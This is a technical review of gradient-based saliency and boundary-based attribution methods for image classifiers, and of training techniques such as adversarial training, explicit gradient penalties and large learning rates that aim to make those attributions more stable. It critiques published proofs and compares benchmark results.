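Bordt and colleagues tracked alignment during training on their generated digits. It started at chance, rose quickly in the early steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. This decline, which adversarial training avoided, looks like the wavy example, where fitting the data makes the gradient worse, but the network still had a test accuracy above 99 percent. Gradients also gained some alignment when the labels were random, with no true rule to learn. Alignment therefore does not measure whether a model has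 learned the right thing.

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using three regularisation methods, which add training penalties or noise to make a model less sensitive to its input. They varied the strength of regularisation and used ten random seeds. They also used an image-generating model to estimate the direction that would make each image more typical of its class, and measured how similar the gradient looked to that direction.

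The similarity rose with regularisation, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Past the peak, the networks became insensitive even to realistic changes, and their accuracy dropped steeply. This experiment comes closest to testing underfitting, and it suggests that gradients are worse when regularisation is very weak or very strong. But the reference direction describes what images of a class look like, so the experiment measures neither faithfulness nor stability.

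Dombrowski and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Moderate decay improved both accuracy and the stability of saliency maps. Stronger decay made the maps even more stable, but accuracy fell sharply. As in the parabola example, an underfitted network can have the most stable attributions, so choosing between models by stability alone could favour the worse one.

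*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) varied dropout and weight decay in classifiers of time series, such as sensor readings, and concluded that regularisation is vital for both accuracy and faithful saliency maps. On one of its measures, light dropout gave better maps than weight decay on every dataset, including one where the accuracies were within 1 percent of each other. Too strong a penalty stopped a network from learning a two-class task. Accuracy and faithfulness are evidently related, but similar accuracies did not imply similar faithfulness.

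Two other studies use attributions to follow what a model learns. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), features shared by several classes became more prominent during adversarial training, then faded once the network began to overfit. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) describes text classifiers whose training examples usually began with a planted word that gave away the label. The validation examples had no such word. The share of attribution on the planted word peaked around the third pass through the data, while validation accuracy stayed high.

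In the second study, the attributions showed that the model relied on a false clue, which the accuracy figures did not reveal. The experimenters could recognize this because they already knew which word was false. Without that knowledge, faithful attributions for a poorly fitted model look the same as those for a good one.

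## Whether attributions describe the nearest boundary

Saliency maps of adversarially trained image classifiers tend to follow the object's outline more clearly than those of standard models. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because a good attribution describes the decision boundary nearest to the input, and gradients come closer to doing so in adversarially trained models. They also propose attributions that start from the boundary itself, which should help with standard models too.

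### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The normal of the nearest boundary explains a classification.
2. The input gradient is close to that normal if gradients change slowly between the input and the boundary.
3. Gradients change slowly in robust models, meaning models whose predictions survive small changes to the input.

Wang and colleagues regard the normal to a linear classifier's decision boundary as the only faithful explanation. A ReLU network's boundary has many flat pieces with different normals, and they choose the nearest piece as an intuitive extension of the linear case. This is a choice about what an explanation should describe, so no experiment can prove it right. It suits someone who wants to know which small change would alter the prediction, because the nearest normal is usually parallel to the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

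The normal at the nearest boundary point is less useful to someone who wants the rule that separates the classes. In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the boundary point nearest to (0, 1) is close to a crest, and its normal is 5 degrees from the true normal (0, 1). But the boundary point nearest to (0, 0.05) is on the side of a wave, where the normal is 61 degrees from it.

Wang and colleagues support the second premise with their Proposition 1. Suppose that for every x′ within a distance δ of the input x,

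‖∇S(x′) − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x′ − x‖

If the nearest boundary point x′ is also within δ, and n is the normal there, the proposition states that

‖n − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x′ − x‖

In the proof, n is ∇S(x′), so the conclusion is the assumption applied to one point. This n also differs from a boundary normal because it doesn't have length 1 and S is the logit of a single class.

The linear example F = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5 shows why both differences matter. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so λ = 0 and the proposition implies a gap of zero. But the unit normal (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (3, 4) differ by a vector of length 4. If S is the logit f_1, its gradient is (2, 5) at both the input and the boundary. The gap is then zero, but (2, 5) is still 15 degrees from the normal. Using the score difference for S and comparing directions instead of raw vectors would fix both problems.

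Even for the score difference, the bound can be very loose. At (0, 1) in the wavy example, the smallest valid λ is about 29 and the boundary is 0.903 away, so the bound is 26. The actual gap between the two gradients is 1.9, which is still large because they point 59 degrees apart. Wang and colleagues suspect that such mismatches are common in trained networks, since attacks that recompute the gradient at every step usually beat attacks that follow the first gradient.

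### The theorem for one-layer networks

For the third premise, they cite earlier work linking robust predictions to stable attributions, and they add a theorem of their own. In the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2022, it covers a one-layer network, ReLU(Wx), whose output they average over normal noise of spread σ. The gradient of the smoothed score for class i is

Φ(w_i·x / (σ‖w_i‖)) w_i

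where w_i holds the weights for class i and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. They prove that the gradients at the input and at the nearest boundary point differ by at most an amount that shrinks as σ grows.

As in the one-layer model of Bhusal and colleagues, the input affects the gradient's length but not the line it lies along. For a weight vector w_i of length 1 and two inputs at which w_i·x is 1 and 0, the gradients have lengths 0.98 and 0.50 when σ = 0.5, and 0.69 and 0.50 when σ = 2. The larger σ reduces the difference in length from 0.48 to 0.19, but the angle between the gradients is zero for both values. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a deep network's gradients would turn towards the boundary normal. Also, w_i is not generally perpendicular to the boundary, because the boundary's direction depends on the other class's weights too.

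The 2021 preprint had a different theorem, with a bound proportional to 1/σ. In its proof, Wang and colleagues replaced the distance to the boundary with a guaranteed minimum for that distance. This step is invalid in an upper bound, because the true distance may be larger.

They also tested the idea on a ResNet-50, using 500 images and 50 noisy copies of each. The gap between SmoothGrad at the input and SmoothGrad at a boundary point shrank as the noise increased. But they did not correct for gradient length, which smoothing also tends to reduce.

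### Did the gradients align or only shrink?

The main experiment compares the saliency map at each input with the gradient at the closest boundary point found. Wang and colleagues used 1,500 ImageNet images and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet-50 under test classified correctly. On ImageNet, the average gap between the two was 8.48 for the standard model and 0.41 for a model adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 3.0.

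The vectors cannot have had unit length, because two unit vectors never differ by more than 2. Shorter gradients alone could therefore have narrowed the gap. Wang and colleagues' conference slides also give cosine distances, which do not depend on length. The table converts these to approximate angles, taking cosine distance to be one minus the cosine of the angle.

| Data and training | Mean gap | Cosine distance | Approximate angle | Mean boundary distance |
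|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 8.48 | 0.28 | 44° | 0.548 |
| ImageNet, adversarial (ℓ2, 3.0) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 30° | 2.617 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 59.96 | 0.44 | 56° | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (ℓ2, 0.5) | 1.23 | 0.05 | 18° | 1.096 |

The gap shrank mostly because the gradients became shorter. If the two gradients in each comparison both have a length of about L, the gap is L times the square root of twice their cosine distance. On that assumption, adversarial training made the ImageNet gradients about 14 times shorter, while better alignment reduced the gap by a factor of only 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the factors are about 16 and 3.

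Adversarial training is expected to cause this kind of shrinkage. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that, for a simple class of models, training against ℓ∞ perturbations tends to shrink the weights of features that are weak relative to the perturbation size.

Still, the improvement in direction is real, and it is more impressive given how much farther away the boundary was. The boundary was almost five times as far away in the adversarially trained ImageNet model and nine times as far in the CIFAR-10 one, so the gradient had more distance over which to turn, yet it turned less. This supports the idea that gradients change direction more slowly in these models.

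The evidence is weaker on whether the gradients match the boundary normal, because each comparison uses two gradients of the same logit. An offset shared by all logits could affect both gradients without moving the boundary. On ImageNet, the search also failed for over a quarter of the images on both models in the table, so the comparisons for those images did not involve the boundary.

The models adversarially trained with ℓ∞ perturbations had larger gaps, 2.25 for perturbations up to 4/255 and 1.61 for perturbations up to 8/255. Without cosine distances for these models, we can't tell whether their gradients were worse aligned or just longer.

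### Attributions that start from the boundary

The boundary-based saliency map takes two steps:

1. Search for the class-changing input x′ closest to x.
2. Return the gradient at x′ of the logit for the original class.

At (0, 1) in the wavy example, with F instead of a logit, this gives (−0.08, 1), while the plain saliency map gives (−2, 1).

The other boundary methods add up gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes Integrated Gradients as a short loop that starts each feature's attribution at zero. At each point on the path, the loop multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's step to the next point and adds the result to the feature's attribution. Using more points brings the attributions closer to the exact integrals but requires more gradient computations.

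Boundary-based Integrated Gradients uses the boundary point x′ as the baseline instead of a black image, and follows the straight line from x′ to x. Wang and colleagues used 20 points on this line. With F as the output, the attributions add up to F(x), because F is zero at x′. At (0, 1) in the wavy example, the attributions are 0.10 for x1 and 0.90 for x2.

The linear example shows how this differs from ordinary Integrated Gradients. There, x − x′ is parallel to the normal n, and the attribution of feature i works out as

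F(x) × n_i²

The boundary version gives attributions of (7.2, 12.8) for the input (3, 4) and (10.4, 18.6) for the input (10, 1). Feature 2 always receives 64 percent of the total, because the split depends only on the direction of the boundary. In the ordinary version, with a baseline of (0, 0), feature 2 receives 64 percent at the first input but only 12 percent at the second.

A boundary baseline also avoids a known fault of fixed baselines. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero because it matches the baseline, even if it belongs to the object. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a black dog and a white dog was classified as a Labrador retriever. Integrated Gradients highlighted different dogs depending on whether the baseline was black or white. The boundary version highlighted the black dog.

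*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) similarly argues that a baseline defined by the model removes the ambiguity of choosing one by hand. But some ambiguity remains, because different norms and search methods lead to different boundary points.

Adversarial Gradient Integration runs a PGD search towards each of several other classes and adds up gradients along each search's curved path. Wang and colleagues used 15 steps per search on ImageNet.

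One objection to curved paths is that they can treat interchangeable features differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, and the path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The output changes only on the second leg, when only the second feature changes, so that feature gets all the credit, whereas equal treatment would give each feature half.

### The localisation test

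Wang and colleagues compared these attributions using ImageNet's bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled object. The table gives three of their measures for the standard ResNet-50. Higher is better in each column.

| Attribution | Overlap of positive pixels with the box | Share of positive attribution inside the box | Positive share of attribution within the box |
|---|---|---|---|
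| Saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-based saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Using the nearest boundary's gradient did not improve on the plain saliency map on any of these measures. This casts some doubt on the first premise, since the boundary-based saliency map is its most direct application.

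Wang and colleagues reply that one boundary piece may not capture all the relevant features, and that the integrated version does better because it includes more nearby boundaries. But a straight line to the nearest class-changing input cannot cross any other decision boundary, because every closer input has the original class. The line can cross several linear regions of the ReLU network, but the gradients in those regions need not be perpendicular to any real piece of boundary. The integrated version therefore averages more gradients without including the normals of more boundaries.

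A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the method produces mostly positive attributions. Near a flat boundary, it squares each component of the boundary's normal vector, which never gives a negative value. This would explain the score of 0.87 in the last column, where a map with random signs would score 0.50.

Extra positive pixels also raise the overlap, which is the number of positive pixels inside the box divided by the number of pixels that are positive, inside the box, or both. If the box covers half the image, the overlap is 0.33 when a random half of all pixels are positive and 0.38 when a random 61 percent are. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients could therefore gain its whole advantage on this measure without localising any better.

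The middle column is harder to explain by squaring, because making random pixels positive does not move attribution into the box. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients beats the ordinary version by 0.04 in that column but does no better than SmoothGrad. Squaring could still contribute, since it gives more weight to the largest gradients. Comparing the boundary-based method with a squared saliency map would separate the effect of squaring from that of using the boundary, but the study did not include one.

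On the adversarially trained model, the median score was 0.74 for boundary-based Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.60 for both saliency maps. These scores do not support the 2021 preprint's conclusion that, on robust models, ordinary Integrated Gradients gives effectively the same explanations as the boundary-based version with much less computation.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether, on the standard model, images with better alignment had better localisation. Saliency maps closer to the boundary gradient tended to have higher overlap (a correlation of 0.40) and more positive attribution inside the box (0.46), but the correlation with the positive share within the box was −0.19. They again measured closeness with raw vectors, so the correlations may partly reflect differences in gradient length.

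Bounding boxes are also weak ground truth. Wang and colleagues found many that missed relevant objects or included too much background. Even a perfect box shows only where the object is, not which pixels the model uses. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. Wang and colleagues recommend methods such as Grad-CAM for locating objects and gradient methods for checking whether a network relies on irrelevant features. A localisation score is therefore poor evidence about which attribution is more faithful.

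### When a search fits one model's boundary too closely

*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that, because training data are usually far from the decision boundary, the boundary's exact position near an input may be partly an accident of training. A search that exploits such accidents would, in the paper's terms, overfit the boundary. The paper also criticises Adversarial Gradient Integration because a search aimed at one class may cross into several others before reaching it.

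Their remedy comes from transferable attacks, which look for changes that fool many models at once. AttEXplore repeats these steps, ten times by default:

1. Make 20 altered copies of the current image. For each copy, add noise, rewrite the image as a sum of wave patterns, randomly rescale the patterns and convert the result back into pixels.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over the copies.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
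4. Multiply this step by the average gradient, pixel by pixel, and add the result to the attribution.

The step has the same sign as the average gradient at every pixel, so each product is positive or zero. The final map therefore shows how strongly each pixel affects the loss, but not whether the pixel counts for or against the predicted class.

Zhu and colleagues derive completeness for the loss from a first-order approximation and drop the error term. Their method takes ten steps of fixed size and uses gradients from altered copies instead of the path itself, so the attributions need not add up to the change in the original model's loss.

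The table gives some of their insertion and deletion scores for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. These scores come from adding or removing pixels in order of attribution.

| Attribution | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.236 | 0.020 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.227 | 0.042 |
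| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.380 | 0.047 |
| AttEXplore | 0.420 | 0.029 |

No boundary method is best on every test. AttEXplore had the best insertion score, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had better deletion scores. Adversarial Gradient Integration did much better than boundary-based Integrated Gradients on insertion but worse on every localisation measure in Wang and colleagues' table. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients scored below the plain saliency map on insertion for all three convolutional networks, but above it on a vision transformer (0.422 against 0.373).

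The boundary search probably does not explain AttEXplore's success. A version without the attack-based alterations had an insertion score of 0.258, almost the same as the saliency map's. Replacing the wave-pattern alterations with PGD gave 0.290, while the full method gave 0.402 at the same settings. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging the gradient over many randomly altered versions of the image, much as SmoothGrad does.

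The map therefore has the same weakness as a smoothed one. A boundary that many models share may reflect the true rule better, but it can leave out the quirks of an individual model's boundary that explain that model's mistakes.

### A path that avoids steep regions

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, change the path that Integrated Gradients follows from baseline to input, but do not search for the nearest boundary. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network's output was almost constant except near the boundary, yet Integrated Gradients gave very different attributions to points in the same flat region. The attributions were worst for points whose straight path from the baseline ran mostly through steep parts of the output.

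Geodesic Integrated Gradients looks for a path that travels as little as possible through steep regions. When there are few features, it samples thousands of points, links each to its nearest neighbours and weights each link by its length times the average gradient magnitude along it. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight. For images, an optimiser starts from a straight line and bends it away from large gradients while keeping it near the original line.

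They justify the method with a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output:

Σ_i |A_i| = |S(x) − S(b)|

The axiom rules out large positive and negative attributions that cancel each other. The theorem states that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic, which is a shortest path when length depends on the model's gradient.

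The theorem is false. For S = 2x1 − x2, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the derivatives are constant, so every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1, so no path can satisfy the axiom here. No path should satisfy it either, because feature 2 lowers the score.

The error comes from assuming that a geodesic must follow the gradient. Under their definition, the length of a path is the total rise and fall of the output along it, so any path on which the output never reverses direction is as short as possible. The straight line is often such a path. The shortest-path algorithm minimizes a different quantity, which increases with movement in any direction through a steep region. Minimizing it makes the path avoid such regions, but the theorem does not cover this quantity.

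In experiments on 100 photographs with a ConvNeXt network, masking the pixels ranked highest by the geodesic method lowered the class probability more (a score of 0.27) than masking those ranked highest by Integrated Gradients (0.21) or at random (0.16). Salek and Enguehard gave no confidence intervals and did not test the other boundary methods. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for Integrated Gradients.

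Two of the paper's formulas would cause problems if implemented as printed. The quantity to minimise subtracts the gradient term, which would attract the path to steep regions, although the text describes a path that avoids them. A formula for the shortest-path version multiplies the summed gradients by each feature's total change. This would give black pixels zero attribution when the baseline is black, which is one of the faults the method is meant to fix. Multiplying each gradient by its own step, as in the paper's general definition, avoids this second problem.

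### A linear model fitted across the boundary

Instead of using the gradient at one boundary point, one can estimate the boundary's direction from many points. Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw 150 random points within a distance of 0.2 from the input.
2. From each point, search for a nearby input with a different class, then search back from there for an input with the original class. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary.
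3. Fit a logistic regression to all the pairs, and use its weights as the attribution.

The weight vector is perpendicular to the plane that best separates the pairs, so it gives the average orientation of a patch of the boundary. For the input (0, 1) in the wavy example, accurate searches would place almost all the pairs near crests. The fitted boundary would be close to the line x2 = 0.1, with a normal near (0, 1).

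The fit needs only the model's predicted classes. Three of the four search methods that Khadka and colleagues tested use gradients, but the fourth uses only the model's outputs, so the approach can also work without access to the model's internals.

ABLE was compared with LIME, which fits a weighted linear model to randomly changed copies of the input, and with three LIME variants, on six tabular datasets and three kinds of network. Fidelity was measured as R², which is 1 when the linear model reproduces the network's probabilities exactly. ABLE averaged 0.906 with PGD searches, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best variant. ABLE was also slightly more stable: after a small change to the input, the average overlap between the old and new sets of five most important features was 0.915 with PGD and 0.932 with a single-step search, compared with 0.903 for the best LIME variant.

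The difference in fidelity may overstate ABLE's advantage, because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from the neighbourhood that method samples. The model is harder to approximate over a wider neighbourhood.

The results may not carry over to images, since the datasets had at most 54 features. Two contain only categorical features, such as a mushroom's colour, which Khadka and colleagues converted to numbers. A boundary point may therefore lie between two categories and not correspond to any possible input.

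### Choosing a method and its search settings

A boundary method is most useful for finding what separates an input from the nearest different decision. It can also help when the plain gradient is almost zero or when any fixed baseline would be arbitrary. It makes sense to first measure the angle between the gradients of F at the input and at the boundary point. If the angle is only a few degrees, the plain gradient already gives the direction of the nearest boundary, and the boundary attribution adds little. If the angle is large, as it was on average for Wang and colleagues' standard models, the plain gradient describes how F changes around the input rather than what separates the input from the nearest different decision.

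The choice of norm affects the attribution even when the boundary is flat. In the linear example, the nearest boundary point to (3, 4) in the ℓ2 norm gives attributions of (7.2, 12.8). In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves both features by the same amount, so the attributions become (8.6, 11.4) and feature 2's share falls from 64 to 57 percent.

An imperfect search for the nearest boundary point can change the boundary-based saliency map more than it changes Boundary-based Integrated Gradients. From (0, 1) in the wavy example, a search may stop at the local minimum near the next crest, 0.930 away instead of 0.903. The gradient there is (0.25, 1) instead of (−0.08, 1), so the saliency map's attribution of x1 changes sign. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients gives about (0.10, 0.90) from either point. The two results agree partly because the crests happen to have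 the same height, but also because averaging along a line makes the result depend less on the gradient at its end.

A search that finds closer points does not necessarily improve the benchmark score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the adversarially trained model, boundary-based Integrated Gradients localised objects slightly better with PGD alone than with all three searches. For AttEXplore, increasing the number of steps from 5 to 30 improved the insertion score from 0.399 to 0.403 but worsened the deletion score from 0.029 to 0.034. Tuning a search to such scores may therefore make it find more distant boundary points, so the distance to the point found is a better criterion.

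When F is the output, completeness implies that the attributions from boundary-based Integrated Gradients should add up to F(x). If they add up to more, the search may have gone past the boundary, which bisection can correct. If their sum also differs from F(x) − F(x′), the path needs more points.

A published attribution map should report the norm, the distance to the boundary point found, the search methods and their limits, and the class on the other side of the boundary. Repeating the search from several random starting points shows which features keep their rank and sign, and only those features reliably describe the nearby boundary.

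## Training models for more reliable gradients

Researchers can train a model so that its gradients change less from one input to the next, whereas changing the attribution method leaves those gradients as they are.

### How the methods work

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst input within distance ε of each training example. When ε is small, the worst change raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient, so the training acts like a penalty on long gradients. The norm used to limit the change determines how that length is measured. In the linear example F = 3x1 + 4x2 − 5, an ℓ2 change of size ε lowers F by up to 5ε, but an ℓ∞ change lowers it by up to 7ε, because 3 + 4 = 7. A gradient of (5, 0) would give 5ε in both norms. Training against ℓ∞ changes therefore favours gradients concentrated in a few components.

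An explicit penalty adds λ times the squared length of the log-probability's gradient to the loss. In their 2026 study, Mehrpanah and colleagues call this explicit curvature regularisation, although the term contains no second derivatives. The penalty still discourages ripples, because steep ripples have long gradients. In the wavy example, F = x2 − 0.1 sin(20 x1), the squared length of F's gradient averages 3, and removing the ripple would reduce it to 1. A broad effect of the same height, with frequency 2 instead of 20, would add only 0.02.

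Smooth activations remove the kinks of ReLU. In a 2025 study of map complexity, Mehrpanah and colleagues averaged ReLU over a normal distribution with variance 1/β and trained networks with this smoothed activation. On three datasets, the saliency maps became grainier as β increased. Their β is scaled differently from the β in softplus. At β = 100, the largest second derivative is about 4 for the averaged ReLU and 25 for softplus.

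Feature-map smoothing is applied inside the network to the output of a convolutional layer, which is a stack of small images called feature maps. A smoothing block blurs each map, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the mixture to the original maps. Because the sum still includes the originals, the block mainly changes the strength of broad patterns relative to fine ones.

Training with a large learning rate leads to flatter minima without any change to the loss or the network. The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. Near a minimum with curvature λ_w along some weight direction, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by |1 − ηλ_w|. If λ_w exceeds 2/η, the distance grows and training leaves that minimum. A rate of 0.005 allows curvatures up to 400, while a rate of 0.5 allows only 4. Training close to this limit is known as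 training at the edge of stability. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks flat minima more directly, by lowering the loss after the weight change of length ρ that increases it most.

| Method | What the setting controls | Extra work in each training step |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ε: how far the input may move | One or more extra passes through the network |
| Explicit penalty | λ: the price of a long gradient | A second differentiation, about 4 times the total time |
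| Smooth activation | β: how abruptly each unit switches on | Almost none |
| Feature-map smoothing | Filter width: how much detail the blur removes | One small filter |
| Large learning rate | η: the sharpest minimum that training can settle in | None |
| SAM | ρ: how far the weights may move | A second forward and backward pass |

### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of the ℓ∞ argument for networks with one hidden layer. The numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without limit, while ε and the weight decay shrink to zero at matched rates. With a million examples, for instance, both could be 0.01. The trained networks then approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers,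 it has the smallest value of

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α [f]

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values, [f] measures how large the weights must be to produce f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. Penalties on absolute values tend to produce exact zeros, which would explain the sparse maps.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, and its training objective matches ordinary adversarial training only for particular losses. In experiments beyond the theorem's scope, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found sparser gradients even when ε was small enough to keep accuracy close to that of standard training. By their main summary measure, neither weight decay nor adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations increased sparsity, which supports the idea that the ℓ∞ norm contributes to the effect.

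However, sparse gradients are not necessarily stable. If a boundary is a staircase with sides parallel to the axes, the normal to each side has only one nonzero component, but the normal's direction changes by 90 degrees at every corner.

### A trade-off between sparsity and stability

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues measured both properties, motivated by their stability bound for one-layer models. They trained three versions of each network: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and a smoothing block after the first block of layers. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST) and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on ImageNette. They scored attributions on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

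The table gives their results for saliency maps. The Gini index is 0 when every pixel has equal weight and close to 1 when a single pixel has all the weight. Relative output stability, for which lower values are better, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the worst case over nearby inputs with the same predicted class.

| Data | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
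|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| FMNIST | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| FMNIST | Output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
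| ImageNette | Output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets and made them change less when random noise was added to the image. It also worsened output stability on all three. Smoothing reversed much of that loss on FMNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

The worse output stability may not mean that the maps became less stable, because the measure divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose a small input change alters a standard model's map by 100 percent and its logits by 0.5, giving a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 50 percent and 0.2, the ratio rises to 2.5, although the map changes half as much. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less, so some rise in the ratio is expected. The measure also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original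 attribution, which penalises sparse maps because many of their values are near zero.

The benefit of smoothing is uncertain too, because a comparison of filters suggests that results vary between training runs. The Gaussian filter covers 3 by 3 values, but the formula for its spread uses the width of the image. For a 28-pixel FMNIST image the spread is 4.55, so all nine weights lie between 0.109 and 0.115. A mean filter, with nine weights of 0.111, is almost the same. Yet for Integrated Gradients on FMNIST, output stability was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter, compared with 9.19 without smoothing. If the code follows the stated formula, the choice of filter is unlikely to explain the gap between the two smoothed results.

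Accuracy on ImageNette fell by 25.5 percentage points, a surprisingly large drop for a budget of one brightness level, while accuracy under attack rose only from 1.6 to 12.2 percent. Lunk and colleagues saw little loss at small budgets, so the training setup may be partly responsible. The attribution scores also leave out every image that the adversarially trained models got wrong, which is at least a third of the ImageNette test set once smoothing is included.

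Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate saliency maps for FMNIST and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. The students did not know which model had produced each map.

| Rating | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

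In a direct comparison, 58 percent of students found the smoothed model's maps easiest to understand, 27 percent chose the adversarially trained model's, and 15 percent chose the standard model's. But the clearer maps also made less accurate models seem more trustworthy. Students trusted the standard models least, although these were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the others on both datasets.

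### From flat minima to stable gradients

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed a large learning rate as a cheap way to stabilise gradient attributions. Their argument combines two published bounds. One caps a measure of the loss's curvature in weight space at 2/η. The other relates gradients with respect to the weights to gradients with respect to the input. Together they give

input curvature ≤ (weight curvature) / c ≤ 2 / (cη)

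where c depends on the size of the weights and on how strongly each layer's output responds to the input. They conclude that a larger learning rate leads, on average, to lower input curvature. The result makes three assumptions:

1. Training is close to convergence and stable.
2. The loss has continuous second derivatives with respect to both weights and inputs.
3. The quantity c does not fall as the learning rate rises.

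ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption at their kinks. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about c, because weight curvature can change while the classifier stays the same. Take f(x) = a × relu(wx). With a = 1 and w = 1, the squared length of the weight gradient at x = 1 is 2. With a = 0.1 and w = 10, the function is identical, but the squared length rises to 100.01, and c changes by the same factor. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that c rose with the learning rate, but they checked this only on a small three-layer network trained on MNIST.

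*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) warns about this kind of dependence, giving a counterexample in which a robustness guarantee based only on a flatness measure fails by a factor of more than 210. By contrast, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that weight changes do correspond to input changes in deep networks with many classes.

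The proof has a gap even if all three assumptions hold, because a lower upper bound on curvature does not imply lower curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that the distance between the curvature and its bound shrinks as the learning rate rises, but this works against their conclusion. For example, if the bound falls from 20 to 10 while the distance shrinks from 15 to 2, the curvature rises from 5 to 8.

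The bound also concerns the wrong part of the Hessian. For two classes, where p is the probability of the predicted class and H is the input Hessian of F, the input Hessian of the loss −log p is

p(1 − p) ∇F ∇Fᵀ − (1 − p) H

Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the term with H because 1 − p is close to zero for a confident model, but the term they keep also contains the factor 1 − p. At a crest of the wavy example, the dropped term is at least 40 times as large as the kept term, however confident the model is. With two classes, the dropped term is also the only one that can change the gradient's direction. The argument therefore limits mostly the gradient's length, so the case for stable attributions depends on the experiments.

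### Comparing the methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNette. For 500 images per network, they searched for a small input change that shifted the direction of the saliency map as much as possible. Their sensitivity score is the distance between the original and changed maps after scaling each to length 1, apart from a tiny correction for changes in the output. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

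| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation throughout training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation substituted afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
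| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

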